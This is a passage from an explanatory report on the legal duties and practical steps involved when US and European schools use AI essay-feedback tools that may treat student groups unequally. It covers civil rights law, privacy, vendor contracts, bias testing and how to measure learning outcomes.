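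The case is harder to prove if a records system sends the student's race automatically, because the teacher didn't choose to include it. The family would look for evidence that someone in the district decided to include race, or kept sending it after learning that it changed the comments. The department's 2024 document gave a similar hypothetical. A district's software used race among other data to write special-education plans, and recommended separate classrooms more often for Black students than for White students with similar needs. A teacher complained, and the principal replied that the school had no resources to check every plan. OCR said it would have reason to open an investigation.

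For a student's sex, OCR applied much the same three steps under Title IX.

### A tool gives an English learner only grammar corrections

Schools have a duty to treat English learners differently, so telling a tool that a student is an English learner is not suspect in the same way. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by teaching Chinese-speaking students in English without helping them to understand it. The legal question is therefore whether the different feedback actually helps these students.

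Courts usually judge a school's program for English learners by a three-part test from *Castañeda v. Pickard*, a 1981 appeals court decision. The program must rest on a sound educational theory, the school must carry it out effectively, and once it has had enough time to work, it must be helping students overcome the language barrier. Extra grammar help easily meets the first requirement. Feedback only on grammar is harder to defend in a class that teaches argument, because English learners also have a right to take part in the ordinary lessons.

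To win, a family would have to show more than a list of corrections. It would help to compare the comments with those the same essay gets when the student's status is left out, and with those her classmates receive. But a court would look at the whole program. A poor tool may still be legal if her teacher discusses her arguments with her every week, but the family's case is much stronger if the tool supplies nearly all her writing feedback for a year.

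The Equal Educational Opportunities Act is a better basis than Title VI for a claim about language status. The court in *Castañeda* held that the Act's language provision requires no proof of intent, and students can sue under it themselves. Title VI is less certain because it protects national origin, not language as such. Marcus, in *Trump team quietly ends guidance that forced school to accommodate students*, describes a Justice Department memo arguing that treating people differently by English proficiency isn't necessarily national-origin discrimination.

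The federal government has also withdrawn most of its advice on the subject. In August 2025 it rescinded a 2015 letter on English learners' rights, though the letter was never legally binding (Education Week, 2025). In October 2026 the Education and Justice Departments declared seven civil rights documents "not enforceable", including material on English learners (Modan, *Trump administration*, 2026). Craven (2025), writing for an advocacy group, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *The Rights of Students Who are English Learners* (2025) maintain that schools' duties to these students are unchanged. They are right about the statutes, which an agency can't repeal by withdrawing a letter, but schools now have less help working out what the statutes require.

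Disability labels raise a similar problem under different laws. If a tool simplifies its comments whenever it receives the label "learning disability", the school should be able to explain how the change relates to that student's needs. In another example from the 2024 document, a school used AI to write nearly identical plans for all its students with diabetes. The likely violation was that nobody had considered them individually. The same reasoning would apply to an essay tool that treats every student with a learning disability alike. The ADA's rule on effective communication is more relevant if a blind student's screen reader can't connect comments to the sentences they refer to.

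In *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court gave families bringing disability cases an easier standard to meet. It rejected several appeals courts' rule that students suing over their education had to prove the school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment.

### A tool without labels scores one group lower

In the third case, the tool receives only the essay, and it gives Black students lower scores than White students for work of the same quality. Nobody has used race to decide anything, but this may still be disparate impact.

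Until July 2026, OCR could investigate such a gap under Title VI. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's summary, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), OCR first checked whether a policy fell more heavily on one racial or national-origin group. If so, the school had to prove that it needed the policy and had no less discriminatory way to reach the same goal.

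A lower average score for one group would not have been enough evidence against an essay tool, because the essays themselves might differ. The investigator would have needed to compare the tool's scores with human scores, much as testing companies do, and allow for random error in the human scores. The consequences would also have mattered, since an unrecorded practice score does much less harm than one that decides who enters an honors class. If another product scored just as accurately with a smaller gap between groups, the school would have had trouble defending its choice.

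That federal route is no longer available. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order could not itself change the regulations, so the agencies amended them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) did so in December 2025. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) followed, effective July 24, 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a similar rule at the same time, according to Nelson Mullins (2026).

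The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact. Families can still sue over intentional discrimination, but they would have to show that the district chose or kept the tool at least partly *because of* its effect on Black students. Proof that the district knew about the effect and accepted it isn't enough by itself, although a court has more reason to suspect intent if the district ignored repeated complaints.

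The answer differs for other groups:

- **Disability:** The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. Section 504's regulations separately forbid methods that have a discriminatory effect, and the Supreme Court assumed in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) that Section 504 reaches at least some unintended harm. Appeals courts disagree about how much. A student with dyslexia whom a tool regularly underscores could also ask for an adjustment, such as having a teacher score her essays.
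- **English learners:** The Equal Educational Opportunities Act still applies, because it doesn't depend on intent. The family would have to connect the low scores to a language barrier that the school had failed to address.
- **Sex:** Whether Title IX covers unintended effects is disputed, and courts have mostly required proof of intent in private lawsuits.

The executive order covers more than race, so federal officials may decline to pursue a disability complaint based only on unequal effects. The family would then have to go to court.

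Anyone filing a federal complaint may want to check first who will receive it. The U.S. Department of Education's July 2026 announcement still directed complaints to the website of its Office for Civil Rights, but the Daily Herald mentions the "downsizing and transfer" of that office.

### The dispute over disparate-impact rules

The department's main argument against the rules is that they banned conduct Congress had not banned. Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of" race, and the Supreme Court in *Sandoval* called it "beyond dispute" that the statute itself covers only intentional discrimination. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, report that the department also relied on the 2023 decision that largely ended affirmative action in college admissions. The department argues that if the law discourages schools from considering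 race, a rule that makes them watch their numbers by race is hard to justify.

The department also makes a practical argument that schools felt pressure to balance their outcomes by race because statistics alone could put them in violation. Its usual example is discipline, where it says schools punished students differently by race to make the totals look fair.

Supporters of the rules reply that intent is hard to prove and that a careless policy can harm a student as much as a hostile one. Catherine Lhamon, who led OCR under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Education Week that enforcement on issues such as access to advanced courses could suffer. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said districts wrote their policies with the rules in mind even when nobody was enforcing them. The National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) contains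 a joint statement by 60 organizations calling for the rules' return.

The two sides disagree partly about how the old rules worked. Nixon Peabody says a disparity opened an inquiry, and the school could then justify its policy. Lhamon says OCR sometimes found no unjustified impact, so it is an exaggeration to say that a disparity alone proved a violation. However, the burden of justifying the policy fell on the school, and a district with few lawyers might well change a sound policy to avoid the expense.

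The case for some kind of disparate-impact rule is stronger for essay software than for discipline. A program has no motives, so a test based on intent will miss most of the ways it can go wrong. The remedy also need not involve anyone's race, since a developer can usually improve how the software handles dialect or spelling and apply the change to every student. The department's worry would be justified if a developer instead closed a gap by adding points to Black students' scores, which would be disparate treatment. A rule that reacted to every gap in a sample as small as 30 students would also produce many false alarms.

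The Education Department's rule may not last. It took effect without the usual period for public comment, and the law firm Nixon Peabody expected opponents to challenge it in court partly for that reason.

### What the Education Department now says about AI

The department has formally rescinded its November 2024 document on discriminatory uses of AI, according to a notice on the copy on its website. On December 3, 2026, the department announced that it was withdrawing 118 guidance documents, which span several presidencies according to *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026). *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that they included Biden-era guidance on AI bias. Others concerned the inclusion of special-education students and students of color, according to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026).

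The 2024 document stated that it did not have the force of law, so withdrawing it did not make any illegal practice legal. The withdrawal does change what a school can expect from OCR. One example in the document was software that predicted students' future misconduct from biased discipline records. The software received no data on race, so the principal told parents that it must be fair, but it tended to give Black students high risk scores. In 2024 OCR said that this could be different treatment. An essay scorer trained on biased human scores would be a close parallel, but under its current policy OCR would probably want evidence that someone meant to discriminate.

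The department's main statement on AI is now a July 2025 letter, which says schools may spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. In it, the department asks that educators stay in charge, that tools be accessible to students with disabilities, and that schools protect student data and explain their use of AI to families. The letter doesn't tell schools how to test a tool for bias.

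### State laws

Federal changes leave state civil rights laws in place, and some still cover unintended discriminatory effects. Nixon Peabody names California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island as states where institutions may have obligations under such laws. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender, and lets the people affected sue. An Illinois family might have a claim over a racial gap in scores that OCR would no longer investigate.

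Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about education enrollment or opportunities. That could include a system whose essay scores are used for class placement, but probably not one that only comments on drafts. The state postponed the law before it took effect, so districts there should check its current text and start date.

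AI laws written for schools mostly require planning. Tennessee and Ohio require districts to adopt policies on AI, and Illinois told its state board of education to write guidance. A district can comply with such a law without testing a feedback tool for bias.

### Privacy limits on group labels

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts what schools may disclose from student records. A school can share records with a vendor without parents' consent if the vendor does work that school staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control, and has a legitimate educational interest in the information. Software is unlikely to need a student's race to comment on her essay. Sharing her language status or disability accommodation is easier to justify, although an instruction such as "keep each comment under 20 words" discloses less.

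A district can audit the tool without sending the vendor any student labels, by collecting the tool's output and matching it to district records in-house. It can also give identifiable records to an outside researcher under a written agreement, if the study is meant to improve instruction. A counterfactual test is even simpler because it uses invented labels, which reveal nothing about the real writer. When the district publishes results, it should leave out very small groups, since a table row for two Hispanic students with hearing loss could identify both.

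Checking whether software works equally well for everyone, and then correcting it for everyone, treats no student differently by race. Some districts may still worry that an audit by race is now unlawful. In August 2026 the department sent schools a letter about discipline, which said that Title VI and the Constitution prohibit "intentional discrimination, not unintentional disparate impact" and warned schools against considering race when they write discipline policies (Education Week, 2026). Nixon Peabody says that schools must still keep civil rights compliance data, and that data showing consistent treatment can be an institution's best defense against a claim of intentional discrimination.

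### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the software more directly. It classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. This plainly includes software that grades essays.

The Act is less clear about comments without grades. Its wording doesn't require a score, and a comment that an essay lacks evidence is an evaluation that directs the student's next draft. But a listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. A spellchecker should qualify, and a vendor might argue the same for a tool that drafts comments for a teacher to review. Systems that profile individuals never qualify, so a tool that keeps a record of each student's weaknesses and adapts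 its feedback to them would be hard to exempt.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training and test data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The instructions must describe each system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. This would give schools performance figures that US vendors rarely have to publish.

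Schools must follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell students when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public schools must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

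Older law applies in the meantime. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers education and bans indirect discrimination, which is roughly what Americans call disparate impact. Protection against sex and disability discrimination in schools depends more on each country's own laws. EU data protection law also restricts the use of information about ethnic origin and health, which makes audits by group harder. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only under strict safeguards and where other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough.

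### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Equality Act 2010 covers schools and bans direct and indirect discrimination based on race, sex and disability. If a tool puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the school must show that using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act exempts the content of the curriculum but not how schools teach it, so it would normally cover a feedback tool. Schools must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. In England, parents take disability claims to a specialist tribunal, while claims about race or sex go to the county court.

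The Department for Education in England also publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools. In them, it asks developers to test products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and to test new versions before release. Testing new versions is useful for feedback tools because a new model can suddenly change the comments. But the standards set no limit on differences between groups, so a product could meet them without anyone having compared its comments for pupils of different races.

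UK data protection law is more helpful to auditors because it expressly allows organizations to process data on ethnic origin and health to monitor equality of treatment, provided they don't use the data to make decisions about particular individuals.

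## Choosing, setting up and monitoring a feedback tool

Klein reported that the federal guidance on AI bias is gone, so US districts have to design their own checks, and many have not yet done so. *How Districts Can Align AI with Students’ Civil Rights* (Burch, Byon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders in 27 large urban districts. More than 80% said their AI contracts contain at least four privacy and data protections, but only about half had any procedure for assessing bias. Smaller districts have fewer staff and probably do less. According to the Gates Foundation's *Buying blind*, most districts have no standard way to evaluate AI tools before buying them, and rely on vendors' demonstrations, peer referrals, cost and brand.

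### Before approaching vendors

A district should first check whether its students may use such a tool. Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas (2026), in *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*, report that in September 2026 New York City effectively banned most student-facing AI through eighth grade. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for its roughly 378,000 students.

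The district next decides whether comments go straight to students or to a teacher first. Students get direct feedback within seconds, but they also get the tool's mistakes. Sending comments to teachers first is safer in the first year, and the district can see from the teachers' changes where the tool goes wrong.

One named official should be responsible for the decision, as Burch and colleagues recommend for high-stakes AI. Teachers of English learners and special-education teachers should help write the requirements. In 65% of the surveyed districts, teachers had little or no part in buying AI. More than two million students take WIDA's English tests each year. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, researchers have asked educators for their views before WIDA adopts any automated scoring or feedback. The educators often raised concerns about bias related to language background,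 digital literacy and disability access.

### Questions for the vendor

*Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026) contains sample contract clauses for states that buy tests. A district can work with a lawyer to adapt many of them for a feedback tool.

| What to ask for | Why it matters | What to do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions the product gives the model, including anything it adds from school records | The product may add a student's group to the prompt without the teacher knowing | Keep the product disconnected from student records |
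| A list of the student data that reaches the model, and of every company that receives it | A privacy policy may not say which data can affect the comments | Use accounts without names or demographic data |
| The model's name and version, and notice before either changes | A new model can change the comments overnight | Sign a short contract and run regular checks |
| Results by student group, separately for scores and comments | A good average can hide poor results for a small group | Treat the tool as untested |
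| Permission to test the product in bulk and publish the results | Staff can't submit thousands of essays by hand | Choose another product |

Rupp accepts that vendors may keep some technical details private, such as their code and training data. A vendor may want to keep its prompts private too. Letting the district's reviewer read them under a confidentiality agreement would be a reasonable compromise.

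Rupp's clauses also require bias analyses before launch and at every major model update. If a gap exceeds an agreed limit, the vendor must report it within a set number of days and then fix or restrict the system. The contract needs this limit because the vendor could otherwise call any gap small. A state has far more power to demand such terms than a district with 900 students, so small districts have good reason to buy together.

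### Reading a vendor's accuracy study

Tamara Tate, a researcher who has tested ChatGPT as an essay scorer, advises schools to ask how often a tool's score exactly matches a human's on individual essays, and how often it comes within one point. FutureEd explains that average scores aren't enough to judge a tool by, because ChatGPT can estimate a school's average well and still score individual students wrongly.

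EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026) reports on 1,764 answers to questions from STAAR, the Texas state test. The tool matched the official score exactly on 80.4% of them and came within one point on 98.3%, according to figures CoGrader published in November 2026. By comparison, two trained human raters matched exactly 63% to 75% of the time.

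The tool came within one point on 99.7% of short answers and 96.0% of extended ones, but that is easy on a short scale. If an answer can earn 0, 1 or 2 points, software that gives every student a 1 is never more than a point off.

The choice of test answers is a bigger problem. They came from the state's released scoring guides and rater-training materials, and the tool uses those guides as examples when it scores. The announcement doesn't say whether CoGrader excluded the test answers from those examples. If it didn't, the tool may have had access to the correct scores. States also tend to choose training examples that illustrate a score clearly, so these answers may be easier to score than ordinary student work.

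The announcement gives no results by race, sex, language status or disability, and a tool could treat these groups very unequally and still reach 96% overall. If English learners wrote a tenth of the extended answers and all the large errors were in scoring their work, the tool would be more than a point off on 40% of their answers. This is an extreme case, but only results by group can rule it out. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's own scoring system, includes an appendix on how student groups performed on each question. A district can reasonably ask a vendor for the same.

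### Whether to require a bias test before any contract

*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026), published in The Hechinger Report, proposes that AI tools that teach, assess or track children should have to pass a bias test before they are eligible for district contracts. Evaluators would submit nearly identical student work with different names, speech patterns and clues to the writer's background, and compare the tool's responses. Shauna Knox, who used to work at the US Department of Education, would add the test to the privacy check that most districts already run. Knox also calls for retesting while students use the tool, but concedes that almost no district has the staff, training or technology for this.

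Testing before signing a contract makes sense because the district can still decide not to buy the tool. A year later, teachers may have built their lessons around it. The main objection is the cost to small districts. Thousands of US districts have fewer than 1,000 students, and some have only a few English teachers. A test with 30 essays would be cheap, but whether a tool passed would depend largely on luck. It would also be wasteful for a hundred districts to test the same product separately.

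Knox doesn't say in the proposal how large a difference a tool may show and still pass. A test that changes only names and writing style would also miss a tool that reacts to labels from school records.

The best solution is to keep the requirement but let districts share the testing. Burch and colleagues suggest having county offices or regional agencies run or pool bias reviews for several districts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) proposes statewide purchasing rules and state technical help, because many districts can't check vendors' claims themselves. A small district could then buy a tool that had recently passed a bias review with similar students, and run only a short check of its own settings.

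Until shared tests exist, a strict ban on untested tools would mostly affect small districts. The ban would be justified for tools whose scores help decide who enters an honors class. For practice comments that a teacher reads first, a short trial with a right to cancel is a reasonable alternative.

### What to tell the tool about students

Withholding group labels from the tool is the easiest safeguard, and staff can verify it by checking the product's data settings. It does not prevent problems that come from the essay itself.

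Teachers can keep some of the benefit of personalization by replacing the label with a specific teaching need, as the Texas teacher Katrina Sacurom does. She told Sparks that she would never use motivation to gauge writing ability, because it can change with the task or topic.

Each need should describe a task for the tool, such as "Ask her to explain how each quotation supports her claim." A description like "She is a weak writer who needs simple feedback" could lead the tool to give less demanding comments. In the Stanford experiment, labels about low achievement and low motivation also changed the comments, although neither names a demographic group. The district should give each need an end date, so that a goal from September doesn't limit the comments in March.

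A third option is to apply the same criteria to every essay, for example by requiring at least one comment each on the claim, the evidence and the organization. This should prevent the tool from giving some students only grammar corrections, but it can't ensure that every comment is equally demanding. More detailed criteria aren't always better. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that a full rubric raised Llama-3.1 70B's agreement with human raters on a single overall score, from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60. But when the model scored six traits of English learners' essays, the full rubric lowered average agreement from 0.32 to 0.24.

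No published study appears to have compared these three options on essay comments. A sensible default is to withhold labels and use the same criteria for everyone, then add a specific need only where a teacher or a student's plan has identified one. The district should run some essays through the tool with and without the stated need, to check that adding it doesn't eliminate comments on argument.

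### Remedies for unfair scores and comments

If a tool scores too harshly, a district can try to measure the error and add it back. Kucia and colleagues tested five models with downloadable weights and support this approach. When the prompt listed only the names of the traits, Llama-3.1 70B scored the grammar of English learners' essays about one point lower than human raters on a scale from 1 to 5. Its cohesion scores were only 0.12 points lower.

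The researchers also calculated how many human-scored essays it took to detect such an error. Five were enough for grammar. For the same model's overall scores on another collection, with the full rubric in the prompt, the average error was only 0.05 points and took 515 to 1,460 essays to detect. But five essays may be enough to show that grammar scores are too low without being enough to show whether to add half a point or a point and a half. The researchers didn't test whether their corrections improved the scores of new essays.

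Adding the same correction to every score can't close a gap between groups. Suppose a tool scores English learners 1.0 point too low and other students 0.4 too low. Adding 0.5 to everyone's score leaves the gap at 0.6. Using a different correction for each group would close the gap on average, but two students from different groups would then get different scores for identical essays, which raises legal problems.

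Vendors that train their own scoring models can add AI-written essays to the training data. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried this at ETS in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five real essays by students of one racial or ethnic group, and told the models to guess the group and write new essays in the same style. They then added the new essays for every group except White students to the training data of a small scoring model, DeBERTa. They made four versions, which differed in which model wrote the essays and whether it had guessed the group correctly.

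Without the extra essays, the scoring model gave every group higher scores than human raters did, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. With them, the differences ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. The extra essays lowered every group's scores, which the researchers describe as reduced bias, but did not make the model treat the groups more alike. The largest gap between any two groups was 0.03 before the change and between 0.03 and 0.07 after it, depending on the version.

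Essays from wrong guesses also worked about as well as those from correct ones, so any benefit probably didn't come from capturing how a group writes. In a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding essays reduced the overrating of Asian/Pacific Islander students. That experiment gives the method somewhat better support because it adjusted for overall generosity first.

Both remedies change only scores. The closest thing to a tested remedy for comments is the prompt that described African American English to GPT-4, which reduced but did not eliminate the problems in its feedback. No published study appears to have tested a way to stop a tool from praising one group more or giving another mostly grammar corrections. A vendor that says it has fixed such a problem should show comments on the same essays from before and after the change.

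### A worked acceptance test

The numbers in this example are invented. A district of 9,000 students is considering a feedback tool for grades 6 to 8. Staff collect 100 past essays from each of two district assignments, with weak, average and strong writing in each set. They remove the names, and teachers agree on each essay's main weakness before anyone runs the tool.

The district submits nine versions of each essay through the product itself. One has no label, and the other eight each add a sentence with one label, saying that the student is Black or White, is female or male, is or isn't an English learner, or does or doesn't have a learning disability. The tool comments on every version three times, producing 5,400 sets of comments.

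Teachers rate ten sets of comments for each essay, with one randomly chosen set for each of the eight labels and two for the version without a label. Before they start, a staff member covers any phrase that gives the label away, such as "girls like us", and records it separately because it may be a stereotype. The same teacher rates all ten sets for an essay, in random order, on whether the comments would help the student fix the essay's main weakness. A second teacher independently rates a fifth of the sets to check how much the ratings depend on the rater. At two minutes each, the 2,400 ratings take 80 hours, or a day's work for ten teachers.

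Before the test, the district sets a limit of 10 percentage points on the gap. A pair of labels passes only if the whole 95% range for the gap is within that limit in either direction. An unclear result counts as a failure, so the vendor can't benefit from a test that is too small.

If the comments help on *b* essays only with the first label and on *c* essays only with the second, out of *n* essays, then:

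gap = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

In the English-learner comparison, the comments help on 44 essays only when the prompt says that the student isn't an English learner, and on 10 only when it says that she is. The difference is 34 essays out of 200, or 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.8 points.

| Invented comparison | Comments help, first version | Comments help, second version | Gap in points | 95% range | Result |
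|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, run twice | 71.5% | 71.0% | 0.5 | −4.6 to 5.6 | Normal variation |
| White and Black | 71.0% | 69.0% | 2.0 | −3.5 to 7.5 | Pass |
| Male and female | 70.0% | 70.5% | −0.5 | −6.0 to 5.0 | Pass |
| Not an English learner and English learner | 71.5% | 54.5% | 17.0 | 10.2 to 23.8 | Fail |
| No learning disability and learning disability | 70.5% | 63.5% | 7.0 | 0.3 to 13.7 | Fail (unclear) |

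If the gap for learning disabilities stayed at 7 points, even a test of 500 essays would leave a range of about 3 to 11 points. Instead of testing more essays, the district agrees to a one-semester trial if the vendor turns off the data fields for language status and disability. It also tells teachers not to type that information into the instructions.

This decision deals only with labels, so staff also need to check the unlabeled comments on essays that English learners and students with disabilities actually wrote, pooling essays with other districts if necessary.

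The 10-point limit is a judgment, and a tool could pass while leaving several more students in every 100 without the help they need. With a 5-point limit, the test would need about 700 essays to give a completely fair tool an 80% chance of passing each comparison. With only 50 essays, the margin would be about 11 points, so even a fair tool couldn't meet the 10-point limit.

### Teacher review and student appeals

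Tan recommends that teachers review AI feedback before students see it. Jill Barshay notes that this removes some of the speed that makes the feedback attractive. Some places require review. Knox reports that in Oklahoma an educator must check AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom, and that AI can't be the main basis for a grade.

Careful review takes time. CoGrader estimates that a teacher needs five minutes to grade an essay without its tool and two or three minutes with it. Even with the tool, 130 essays would take between four and six and a half hours. If teachers are finishing in one hour, they probably aren't reading the essays.

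Education Week (2025) reports experts' concern that a tool's standards for good writing could influence those of teachers who review its feedback. As a precaution, teachers can note an essay's main weakness before reading the tool's comments. Tate warns of another risk in The Hechinger Report, that a teacher who delegates too much grading may not notice that half the class writes run-on sentences, and so may never teach a lesson on them.

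A district can measure whether review is working. Rupp suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the software, and not penalizing them for reasonable disagreements. A low rate could mean that the comments are good or that nobody is reading them. To find out, staff could add a few deliberately poor comments to the teachers' queue, including some that only praise a weak essay, and count how many the teachers catch. Staff would need to remove any the teachers miss before students see them.

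Students also need a way to challenge feedback. Fairer automated scoring was one of four main themes in comments by 889 seventh- and eighth-graders on the classroom product MI Write (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Latent Dirichlet Allocation approach to understanding students’ perceptions*). A simple process would let a student mark a comment as wrong and ask a teacher to rescore the essay without seeing the software's score.

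Appeals can correct individual errors, but they are weak evidence about the tool as a whole. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Texas districts had people rescore machine-scored state tests and got higher scores. But the districts chose which tests to send, so the results don't show that the machine scored too low on average. Classroom appeals have a similar problem, because confident students and well-informed parents are more likely to complain. A group that never appeals may still be getting poor feedback, so the district should also check a random sample of essays from each group.

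### Retesting after model updates

Rupp's clauses give the buyer the right to approve major changes to a model and see its version history. They also require a plan for returning to an earlier version. A district should rerun the acceptance test after any major update, at least for the label pairs that failed or nearly failed.

Some updates may come without notice. To detect them, staff can keep a private set of 50 essays and run each one through the tool five times every month. They record how long the comments are and what share are praise, grammar corrections and requests for evidence. If any of these measures moves well outside its usual range, something has probably changed and the full test is due. The monthly check can't show whether the tool treats groups equally, but it takes little time once a staff member has automated it.

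Burch and colleagues also recommend an annual report, broken down by race or ethnicity, income, disability and language status, on AI that affects decisions such as placement. For each group, a report on a feedback tool could show how many students used it, how often teachers rewrote its comments, and how many students acted on them. If teachers rewrite 30% of the comments for English learners and 10% of those for other students, someone should read a sample to find out why.

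### Whether each group learns from the feedback

In *Automated feedback and writing*, Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (2023) combined 20 studies with 2,828 secondary and college students and found that automated feedback improved writing by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. That would move an average student ahead of about 71% of the comparison group. However, they estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −1.02 to 2.12 standard deviations, so some uses may do harm.

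Most of the comparisons were with students who received no feedback. In the few comparisons with other feedback, such as a teacher's or a classmate's, the estimated benefit was 0.40, but this estimate is far too uncertain to show that software does better. The studies were published by mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about feedback from current language models.

The meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.40 in first-language settings and 0.72 in second- or foreign-language settings. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it compares different studies rather than students in the same classes. Many second-language writers in such research are college students learning English abroad, so the result is weak evidence about English learners in a US middle school. The meta-analysis doesn't estimate effects by race, sex or disability.

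The MI Write students were part of a randomized trial in three districts during the 2021–22 school year, in which researchers assigned 19 teachers to use the product and 18 to teach as usual. The districts supplied data on every student's race, sex, special-education status and English proficiency. Wilson and colleagues' paper reports what students thought of MI Write but not how it affected their writing. Researchers could use the trial's data to estimate effects by group, but only 50 of the 1,299 students with access to MI Write had limited English proficiency, and 115 received special education. If the comparison group also had 50 students with limited English proficiency, the margin of error for the effect on these students would be about 0.4 standard deviations, and larger after accounting for the similarity of students who share a teacher.

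A district that wants to know whether its students are learning should look beyond revised drafts and collect a new essay that students write without the tool. A student can improve a draft by accepting every correction and still make the same mistakes next time. Fleckenstein and colleagues found average benefits of 0.27 for revisions and 0.65 for new pieces of writing, though this difference could be due to chance.

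Measuring the tool's effect also requires a comparison group. A district can randomly choose which schools start using the tool in September and which start in January, then have all students write an essay in December. Teachers score the essays without knowing which schools they came from, and the district compares the two sets of schools separately for each student group. Measuring the effect on English learners to within 0.15 standard deviations would take at least 340 of them in each set of schools, and more once the analysis accounts for similarities among students at the same school. Most districts would have to run such a trial jointly with others.
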